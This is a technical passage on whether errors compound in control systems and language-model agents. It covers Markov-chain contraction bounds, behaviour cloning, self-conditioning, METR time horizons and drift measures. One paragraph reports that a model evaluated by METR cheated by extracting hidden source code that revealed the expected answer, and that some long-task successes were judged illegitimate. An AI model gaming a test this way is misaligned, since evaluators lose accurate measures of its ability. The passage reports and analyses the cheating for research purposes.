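The baseline and its environment form a *Markov chain*, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The chain's *Dobrushin coefficient* δ is the largest total variation distance, over all pairs of starting states, between the distributions after one step. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) describes it, for a finite chain, as the greatest distance between any two rows of the transition matrix.

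One step of the chain multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most δ. If the distance is d, we can draw one state from each distribution so that the two states are equal with probability 1 − d. If they are equal, their next-step distributions are the same. If they differ, which happens with probability d, their next-step distributions are at most δ apart. The distance after the step is therefore at most δd.

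Now let the agent's next-state distribution differ from the baseline's by at most ε in total variation from every state, and let d(t) be the distance between their distributions after t steps. Imagine that the baseline takes over from the agent for one step. Its result is within ε of the agent's real next distribution and within δd(t) of the baseline's own. Therefore

d(t+1) ≤ δ d(t) + ε.

This is the recursion from the van, with δ in place of λ. Starting from d(0) = 0, the distance never exceeds ε/(1−δ).

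Take an agent whose state is either "on track" or "slipped". The baseline's next state is on track with probability 1 if it is on track now and 0.2 if it has slipped, so δ is 0.8. The agent recovers with the same probability as the baseline but slips with probability 0.01 at each step on track, so ε is 0.01. The bound is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. To find the exact value, let s be the long-run share of time the agent spends in the slipped state. Slips and recoveries must balance, so 0.01(1 − s) = 0.2s, and s = 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. The bound is slightly too high only because an agent that has already slipped can't slip again.

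| Chance of recovery per step | δ | Bound on slipped share | True long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |

The bound in the last row is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If the agent never returns from the slipped state, δ is 1 and there is no ceiling. In the same example, a slip lasts five steps on average when the recovery rate is 0.2. If each slipped step adds one unit of loss, u is 5 and uε is again 0.05 per step.

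Contraction in total variation carries over from the baseline to a nearby agent more reliably than contraction in centimetres does. An agent that stays within one centimetre of a contracting controller everywhere could still push nearby vans apart. But if the agent is within ε of the baseline in total variation in every state, its own coefficient is at most δ + 2ε, by the triangle inequality. If this is below 1, the agent's chain contracts too.

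Some chains recover only over several steps. If every slip takes exactly two steps to repair, an on-track start and a slipped start are still in different states after one step, so δ is 1. After two steps, both are on track. Let δ_k be the coefficient for k steps. The agent adds at most kε of new distance over those steps, and the same argument gives a ceiling of kε/(1−δ_k), which is 2ε here. Mao and Song (2020), in *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains*, prove a bound of this form for general state spaces, with a constant twice as large. When the chain itself changes from step to step, the coefficients multiply, according to *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015), so earlier deviations still shrink despite a few steps with δ at 1 if enough other steps contract.

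The bound applies to the state at a given step, not to the run as a whole. Over 1,000 steps the agent in the example is almost certain to slip at least once, and the baseline never does, so the distributions of their whole runs are nearly as far apart as possible. The agent scores about 95 per cent as much as the baseline on a task scored by time on track, but nearly zero on a task that fails at the first slip, even though the bound of 0.05 still holds.

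Another difficulty arises if the state is everything written so far. Two different texts of equal length then stay different whatever anyone adds to them, so the coefficient is exactly 1 over any number of steps. It can be smaller only if the state is a summary of the text, such as whether a program currently passes its tests, and the summary must contain enough information to determine the probabilities of its own next value.

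### Two runs of one random policy

The distance between two runs can be large even when the distance between their distributions is zero. If a van turns left or right at a fork based on a coin toss, two runs of this policy end up on different roads half the time. Runs of a language model that samples its tokens can diverge in the same way. Comparing one run of the agent with one run of the baseline therefore mixes the effect of the agent's deviations with chance.

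A *coupling* removes the chance part of the gap between runs by specifying how to pair them. In a *shared-noise coupling*, both runs receive the same random draws, and each run's next state is a function of its present state, its action and the draw. Suppose the baseline moves a van from offset x to 0.9x, and a gust then pushes it ten centimetres left or right at random. Two baseline runs with separate gusts typically end up about 32 centimetres apart. With the same gusts, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth per step, as it did without wind. If an agent deviates by up to a centimetre per step, its gap from the baseline stays below ten centimetres, and all of that gap comes from the deviations.

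If the policies are random, their choices need pairing too. The best pairing makes the agent and the baseline pick the same token as often as possible. They then pick different tokens with probability equal to the total variation distance between their token distributions. Goyal's comparisons of disturbed and undisturbed robot runs used a pairing of this general kind.

### Continuous actions cut into tokens

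Many recent robot policies are transformers that output tokens, so their designers map each continuous action to one of a finite set of values, which is called *quantisation*. Suppose the van's commands move it up to 50 centimetres to either side. Fifty two-centimetre bins cover that range, and replacing each command with the middle of its bin changes it by at most one centimetre. The clone can now match the expert's bin exactly, but the rounding error ε_q remains however well it learns.

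In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) combine the theories of exact matching and stability to bound the damage from both sources of error. They assume that the quantised expert is in the class of N policies, that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with state and action, and that two further conditions hold.

- Under shared noise, the environment has exponential incremental stability around the expert's runs.
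- Every policy in the class is smooth in total variation, meaning that the probabilities of its tokens change at most in proportion to the change in state.

With n demonstrations from a random expert, the shortfall is then at most a constant times

H√(log(N/p)/n) + H²ε_q,

with probability at least 1 − p. The first term is the log-loss result with a point per step. The second is Ross and Bagnell's count in a new setting. Rounding displaces the state by an amount proportional to ε_q, and stability stops this displacement from growing. In the displaced state, the clone picks a different token from the one it would have picked on the expert's path with a probability that is also proportional to ε_q. Such a pick may spoil the rest of the run.

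The number of bins required by this argument can be large. Suppose the van's loop multiplies steady deviations by ten, and a metre of offset changes the token probabilities by at most 0.5 in total variation. A rounding error of one centimetre can then displace the van by up to ten centimetres, which gives up to a 5 per cent chance of a different token at each step. To guarantee by this argument that the chance of any different token over 1,000 steps is at most 5 per cent, we would need 50,000 bins instead of 50.

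Even so, the growth is quadratic, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues proved exponential growth for smooth deterministic policies. The difference comes from smoothness in total variation. When a clone with this property drifts slightly, it still mostly chooses as if it were on the expert's path, so it adds little feedback of its own and the stable environment can close the gap. Cao and Xie show that ordinary smoothness, where the action itself changes gradually with the state, doesn't prevent exponential growth.

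A deterministic expert can't satisfy the smoothness condition, because its token jumps from one bin to the next at some exact state. Cao and Xie therefore use a looser condition that ignores jumps of a few bin widths. With evenly bounded bins and a steady expert, the H² term disappears and the loss from rounding is linear in H. If the loop multiplies deviations by C/(1−ρ), their requirement becomes that the expert's action change by less than (1−ρ)/C per unit of state. The same limit applied to how fast a clone's deviation could grow off the path, but it is much stricter here because it applies to the expert's whole action.

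The choice of bins matters as much as their number. Some systems learn their bins from recorded actions, which keeps the rounding error small on average in the expert's states but puts no limit on it elsewhere. Cao and Xie construct a stable environment with a gently varying expert in which such a scheme performs worse than the expert by an amount proportional to H, even with unlimited data and an arbitrarily small average rounding error.

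They also propose a method that doesn't need smooth policies. The learner fits a model of the environment, simulates the entire run in it, and then plays the simulated actions in the real environment without looking at the state. The shortfall due to rounding drops from H²ε_q to Hε_q, but the learner has to find an accurate model as well as an accurate policy, and the environment must be stable without feedback. Cao and Xie prove that learners that build each step's policy only from data up to that step cannot avoid a shortfall of order Hε_q in the worst case, however many demonstrations they have.

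## Do the errors of language model agents compound?

The agent in the earlier two-state example repairs its slips, so it spends only about 5 per cent of its time in the slipped state, however long the task is. The best-known argument that language models can't manage long tasks assumes that they never repair their slips.

### The simplest model

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made the argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the model never undoes an error. A run of t steps is then entirely correct with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a success rate s gives the longest run the model can complete at that rate:

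t = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from this formula, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues draw an optimistic one in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). When p is close to 1, the 50 per cent horizon is about 0.69/(1−p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99 to 99.5 per cent would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it lengthens the horizon from about 69 steps to 138.

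The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that no error is ever repaired. The curve can still be exponential if the second assumption is false. If an agent makes errors at 1 per cent of steps but promptly repairs nine in ten, unrepaired errors occur at 0.1 per cent of steps, and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. So a good exponential fit would show that unrepaired errors occur at a steady rate, but it wouldn't show that the agent is unable to recover from errors.

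### A task with identical steps

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task whose steps are all equally easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. If the total is 7 too high, it stays 7 too high until the model recalculates or makes another error, so in terms of the van example, λ is 1.

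They scored the models in two ways. *Turn accuracy* measures whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no error so far.

The first experiment used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty seems to be keeping a running total while doing both.

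### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall because the history gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone can lower accuracy. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters. But every model did worse as the share of wrong answers in its history rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors.

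Suppose the chance of an error at each turn is 1 per cent plus b times the share of earlier turns that were wrong. The average share of wrong turns then approaches 0.01/(1−b), which has the same form as the van's ceiling. The limit is 2 per cent when b = 0.5 and 10 per cent when b = 0.9. The share can approach this limit very slowly. When b = 0.9, a run of 1,000 turns contains about 53 errors on average, compared with 10 when b is zero, and the error rate is still rising at that point.

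However, self-conditioning can't make the first error come sooner, because until then the history contains no errors. Task accuracy therefore depends only on how the model performs after a correct history, and the early failures of Qwen3-32B must have another cause. Self-conditioning hurts performance in tasks where an agent could otherwise have continued after an error.

Reasoning models showed little of this effect. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.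 Writing out intermediate steps was not enough by itself to prevent the effect, since Gemma3 models that did so still self-conditioned.

Other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs, for example when they include the running total. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, until the extra text filled their context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

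Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one per 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones complete far longer tasks by the measure discussed below.

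Evidence from more realistic tasks is thinner. Sinha and colleagues looked through annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks for runs in which earlier mistakes led to repeated ones. They estimated that this happened in roughly 48 per cent of failed runs on household tasks in a text simulation, 33 per cent on online shopping and 20 per cent on general assistant questions. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and because they come only from failed runs, they don't measure how often an agent makes a mistake and then recovers.

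### Task length in human hours

Real tasks rarely consist of identical steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

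In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the figure literally. Few tasks in the suite were long enough to test such a model. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

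METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also added open-ended tasks, where progress is slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

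### Constant, rising and falling hazards

The *hazard* is the chance that a run fails in the next minute of the task, given that it hasn't failed yet. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant hazard could explain METR's results, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. This is the p^t model with minutes of human work in place of steps. If so, GPT-5's horizon corresponds to a hazard of about 0.5 per cent per minute, and a 40-hour horizon would correspond to about 0.03 per cent per minute.

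If the hazard is constant, the tenth hour of a task is as risky as the first. A rising hazard would suggest that damage builds up, for example because errors lead to more errors or because the model performs worse with a long history. A falling hazard would mean that runs become safer after the early stages, perhaps because the agent uses what it has already built, such as a working set of tests, to catch and repair later errors.

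If an agent's hazard were constant, its 50 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon. The ratio in METR's data is larger. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of roughly five, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it between four and ten for more recent models. It also cites METR's risk report of May 2026, which gave the public frontier a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.5 hours, a ratio of eight. Both horizons have wide margins of error, but the ratio exceeds 3.1 consistently enough to count against a constant hazard. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard matched to their 50 per cent horizon would predict. This is the pattern we would expect if the hazard fell as a task went on.

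The curve METR fits accounts for some of this. In fitting it, METR assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by a fixed factor. For long enough tasks, any such curve implies a hazard that falls in inverse proportion to length, regardless of the data.

The choice of curve matters most when someone needs high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies 99 per cent success on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's type of curve, with a ratio of eight, implies 99 per cent success only on tasks of less than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

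### Why a falling hazard may not mean recovery

Differences between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1 per cent per minute and the other half 10 per cent, and nobody can tell which are which.

| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per minute |
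|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 61% | 78% | 4.5% |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 14% | 48% | 2.3% |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 1.0% |

As tasks get longer, almost all the successes come from the easier kind, so the apparent hazard falls towards 1 per cent even though the agent in this example never recovers from an error. The 50 per cent horizon is about 18 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is about 4.4 minutes, a ratio of 4.1.

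Such differences appear large in METR's repeated runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every one of these tasks, it would get the same result in all six runs on only about 3 per cent of them. Most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 will complete a two-hour task therefore comes from which task it is given, and comparatively little comes from what goes wrong along the way.

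Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reach a similar view by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their statistical model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and it predicts held-out results better than a curve based on length alone. Average difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, though it rises fairly steadily outside that range. This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, under which an agent that succeeded on 95 per cent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46 per cent of 30-minute tasks, because each contains fifteen two-minute stretches (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46).

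Cheating may distort measured success rates on long tasks. An agent that finds the hidden answer doesn't have to complete the intermediate steps, so its success depends much less on the task's length. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes illegitimate. Any illegitimate successes that reviewers miss would make the hazard seem to fall.

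A better test would follow many runs of a single task and record when each one first goes wrong. The running-total experiment comes close, because every turn is equally hard. In that experiment, the hazard rose for small models that didn't reason. I would give this result more weight than the shape of METR's curve as evidence about what happens within a run, although the task is artificial and the models are now old.

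### Recovery and the planted fact

The worry that errors cause more errors is older than language model agents. In text generation, researchers call the problem *exposure bias*. The model trains on correct text but has to continue from its own output, which is the same difficulty that behaviour cloning has with steering. Sinha and colleagues trace one remedy to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues, which proposed reinforcement learning so that a model would train on its own output and learn to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them. The reasoning models' resistance to self-conditioning is at least consistent with that idea.

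A more direct way to study recovery is to plant an error and follow its effect. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* with *world models*, which predict how an environment will change in response to a series of actions. The models kept a written description of the state of a simulated company. The researchers inserted a false statement that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. They then compared the accuracy of predictions for the same planned actions with and without the false statement, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

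One model was recursive. It predicted the state one step ahead, then used that prediction as the starting point for the next. The other listed the changes for all the steps at once, and an ordinary program applied them to the original description. The table shows how many points each model lost because of the false statement.

| Steps ahead | Recursive model | List of changes, early in training | List of changes, fully trained |
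|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Average over all ten | 11.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

In the recursive model, the damage persisted but didn't grow steadily, roughly as it would with λ close to 1. In the fully trained alternative, the damage had almost vanished after ten steps. A false statement about something irrelevant to the score had almost no effect on either model, so an odd sentence in the description wasn't enough by itself to cause the damage.

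It is less clear why the second model recovered, and Wang and colleagues say the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. Feeding predictions back can't fully explain the difference, because the recursive model lost more points at the first step, before it had fed anything back. The fully trained model had also received extra rewards during training, including one for accurate intermediate predictions.

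Feedback doesn't explain all of the decline over longer horizons either. Without any planted error, the recursive model's score fell from 90.2 at one step to 69.5 at ten. In a related comparison on the same simulated company, a model that predicted the final result directly, with nothing fed back, still fell from 89.0 to 74.8. Predicting further ahead is harder even without feedback, and someone who saw only the falling scores could easily mistake this for compounding error.

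These models also had to predict every step without seeing what happened. An agent running the company could check the bank balance and discover that the $5,000 wasn't missing. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent would check the balance and believe what it saw.

### Fine, or badly derailed

*The Horizon Gap* reviews the literature on long tasks and concludes that independent errors are a useful null model but not an established law. It adds that the likely alternative is a split between runs that go well and runs that derail catastrophically, rather than a gentler decline.

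The first part is well supported. Besides the evidence on self-conditioning, the survey cites work on coding agents that found warning signs before a run failed, which a memoryless process wouldn't produce. Another study found that failures cluster at the stage after the agent has located the right code.

The evidence for the second part comes mainly from Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the context window filled up, so running out of memory probably doesn't explain them.

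A split of this kind is consistent with the simplest model. Suppose an agent has one chance in 10,000 at each step of entering a loop that it never leaves. The share of good runs then falls exactly as p^t, and after 5,000 steps about 61 per cent of runs are still fine and the rest are stuck. But the model assumes that any error ruins the run, and this does count against it. A business that operates for millions of tokens presumably survives many small mistakes, and most of the Vending-Bench runs still made money.

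Language model agents may be more like the van whose baseline corrected small offsets but pushed large ones further out. One extra centimetre of slip per step was enough to take that van off the road. If so, an agent's average error rate would reveal little about how its long runs turn out, because that would depend almost entirely on how often it makes an error too large for it to correct. According to the survey, researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

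Benchmark results can also look split because outcomes differ between tasks, rather than between runs of the same task. On METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 consistently succeeded at some and consistently failed at others. An agent that always fails a task may never have been able to do it, whereas one that usually succeeds but occasionally melts down has gone off course in the failed runs. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases.

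## Can contraction be measured in a language model agent?

To measure a contraction rate, researchers need to define the state of a run and the distance between two states. For a van, offset and heading are enough to do both. An agent built on a language model has no ready-made coordinates, and most studies that apply stability terms to such models have measured something other than the distance between two runs.

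### What counts as a state, and what as a gap

An agent's state includes the text in its context window, its saved notes, the files it has changed, the tools it can call and the parts of the outside world it has touched. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) write such a state as a single list: the physical system, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the controller it is currently using, the arrangement of its workflow and its goals. Measuring the distance between two such states requires deciding how much a changed file counts relative to a changed goal. The van's heading needed a weight too, and the equations of motion showed which weights worked, but nobody has such equations for an agent's notes.

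Complete texts that differ once differ forever, so any useful distance compares summaries, and each kind of summary can mislead in both directions. For two runs of a coding agent, the main candidates can go wrong like this:

| Distance between | Can be small although | Can be large although |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the text | one plan keeps the backup and the other deletes it | a long and a short report describe the same fix |
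| Next-token distributions | both runs are about to list their files, which differ | one run is about to write "Done" and the other "Finished" |
| Task states, such as test results | one run has noted a false fact that it hasn't used yet | one run is halfway through a sound edit |
| Final outcomes | one run passed by luck | the failed run missed by one character |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. People usually care about the final outcome, but each run produces only one, at the end, so it can't show whether a gap was shrinking along the way.

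Researchers can also compare *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Hidden states have no canonical distance, so Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, use several and check that the conclusions agree. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that language models tend to move prompts with the same meaning further apart in this space. Forcing that separation to zero at one layer made the outputs less sensitive to wording, so the separation does affect behaviour. A gap between hidden states therefore helps predict what the model will write next, but it is a poor measure of difference in meaning.

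### A steady divergence from GPT-4.1

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that models' drift from their instructions stays bounded in long conversations. They compared smaller open models with GPT-4.1, their trusted baseline, by giving both models the same conversation so far at each turn and computing the KL divergence between their predictions. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user pressed for something more conversational. In another, from the benchmark τ-bench, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal.

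The divergence fluctuated without climbing. Dongre and colleagues explain this with a recursion like the van's, in which each turn pulls the divergence back towards an equilibrium. To locate the equilibrium, they fitted a straight line relating the divergence at each turn to its change by the next turn, then found where the predicted change was zero. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 nats, or 17.6 when they inserted reminders of the original goal.

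Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent, but the same method gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama model a higher value with reminders (15.7) than without them (14.8). The τ-bench results are better evidence that reminders help. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12 per cent in all three models tested. Another language model rated the customers' replies from 1 to 5, and its average scores were 2.7 to 2.9 without reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

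However, these numbers measure per-step deviation, not the gap between two runs, because both models read the same history. A steady per-step deviation is compatible with any contraction rate. The network driving the van, for example, could differ from the trusted controller by a steady centimetre at each step and still end up far from where the controller would have gone. If the history contains the smaller model's own earlier replies, the study does provide some evidence about ε, the deviation in states the agent itself reaches, which showed no sign of growing over eight turns. Testing whether the conversation as a whole would return to where GPT-4.1 would have taken it requires a second conversation that GPT-4.1 conducts by itself.

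The evidence for a restoring pull is also weak. Suppose each turn's divergence is an independent random draw with an average of 15. The next draw is on average 5 lower after a draw of 20 and 5 higher after a draw of 10. A line fitted to the change in divergence against its current value has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at 15, even though nothing is pulling the divergence there. In a recursion with contraction rate λ, the slope would be λ − 1, so a van that removes a tenth of its offset at each step would give −0.1. Without reminders, Dongre and colleagues report slopes of −0.96 for GPT-4.1 compared with itself, −1.05 for the larger Llama model and −1.43 for the smaller one. The first two are close to the −1 that independent draws would give.

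With reminders, the smaller model's slope is −2.44. Taken literally, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1.44 each turn, so the divergence swings from one side of equilibrium to the other, and each swing is 44 per cent wider than the last. The fitted process would then move away from 17.6.

Short series make matters worse, because they tend to produce negative slopes even when the quantity wanders freely. If a number goes up or down by one at each turn on a coin toss, the same line fitted to four turns has an average slope of −1 across all possible sequences of tosses. This bias shrinks as the series gets longer, but the rank correlations in the paper are all values that are possible with exactly seven pairs of turns, which suggests that each fit used a single averaged series of eight turns.

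Dongre and colleagues offer their recursion as a way to interpret the data, not as a proof. It bounds the distance from equilibrium by a fading term plus (ε − δ)/(1 − λ), where ε here is the upper limit on the random noise and δ is the average strength of the reminders. This bound can't always hold as written, because if δ is larger than ε it eventually becomes negative, and a distance can't be negative.

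### Loops that settle down

Other researchers repeatedly feed a model's output back to it and track how the text changes. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops with a small DeepSeek model, both starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning, and in the other, to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea.

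Tacheny measured similarity between sentences with text embeddings, rescaled to match human judgements, so that a score of 1 means the same meaning. In the rewriting loop, successive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. With the middle of three settings for how tight a cluster must be, the sentences formed one cluster up to step 18 and another from step 21 to the end. In the negation loop, successive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and no clusters formed under any setting. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop *contractive* and the negation loop *exploratory*.

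Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds each. The text tended to alternate between two forms, so that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means exact alternation, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83. The alternation persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated among four models. It also appeared in other tasks that a model can reverse, such as translating a text back and forth.

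These are real regularities, but they describe what one run does over time, whereas contraction in control theory compares two runs. Tacheny states that the framework does not assume contraction in the classical sense. If a perfect paraphraser runs one loop from "The meeting is at three" and another from "The meeting is at five", both may quickly settle on the same phrasing, but the two-hour difference should remain after 50 rounds because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Such a loop contracts in wording, but in meaning its λ is 1. If the model once misreads three as five, later rounds will reword the mistake without correcting it. The lag along the road of the van that braked for a moment persisted in the same way.

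Two runs can even settle into the same cycle and stay apart. If one is at form A while the other is at form B, they swap places every round. Runs can also converge on each other without either settling, as in the earlier example where every run went to minus infinity and all the gaps halved. So the fact that the negation loop wanders doesn't show that two copies of it would separate.

Jaca and colleagues come closest to comparing two runs. They added a small random disturbance of fixed size to the numbers that represent a prompt, let the model continue without random sampling, and compared its hidden states with those of similar runs. The gap grew in jumps instead of at a steady exponential rate. One would expect this from a system that writes tokens, because the disturbance stays small until the runs pick different tokens and begin continuing different texts. A single λ describes this behaviour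 badly because most of the growth happens on a few steps.

Jaca and colleagues also find that the gap stays bounded, and they take the bound and the sensitivity together as a sign of chaos. This kind of bound gives little reassurance about an agent's trajectory deviation. One of their distance measures depends on the angle between two hidden states, so it can't exceed 2 even for unrelated texts. A large gap in hidden states also doesn't mean that a task has gone wrong, because two very different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer.

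*ControlJEPA* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's hidden states to satisfy a contraction inequality. The method draws a straight line between the hidden states at the start and end of a passage. V is the squared distance of an intermediate state from that line, divided by the squared length of the line. Training penalises the model whenever V at the next token exceeds γV + τ, where γ is below 1 and τ is a small allowance. If the model always met this condition, V would stay below τ/(1 − γ), by the same sum used to find the upper bound in the van example.

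The method raised accuracy by about ten percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But it does not fully bound deviation, because the line runs between the passage's own endpoints, so a model that heads straight for the wrong answer has a V of zero. Nguyen and colleagues also keep the penalty soft, since they prove that hidden states kept too close to the line lose much of their capacity to express different predictions. Their guarantees cover only the training data.

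### Bounds that start from the answer

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes bounding an agent's drift with a contract. Some of the contract's rules are absolute, such as never revealing personal data. Others, such as keeping a professional tone, allow brief lapses. A monitor checks every turn and, after a lapse, prompts the agent to try again. A drift score D, between 0 and 1, combines the share of broken rules with how far the agent's mix of actions differs from a reference mix.

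The paper's main theorem assumes that D changes over time according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Drift builds up at a constant rate α, the contract removes it at a rate γD, proportional to the current drift D, and the last term adds random noise. On average, the two rates balance when D = α/γ. With α at 0.02 per turn and γ at 0.2, for example, drift would hover around 0.1. This is the van's ceiling ε/(1−λ) in continuous time, with α in place of ε and γ in place of 1−λ. The algebra is correct, but the equation assumes the pull back towards the baseline that a contraction analysis would have to establish. One corollary is that average drift stays below 1 if γ exceeds α, but the drift score can't exceed 1 anyway.

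Bhardwaj tested the prediction in 12-turn sessions in which four models gave financial advice. Under the equation, average drift changes fastest at the start and then levels off. GPT-5.2's score instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other three models' scores also rose in the second half. Bhardwaj takes the curves as confirmation, partly because they never reached the contract's alert level. But a curve that is still rising when the session ends can't show whether drift has a ceiling or how high it is.

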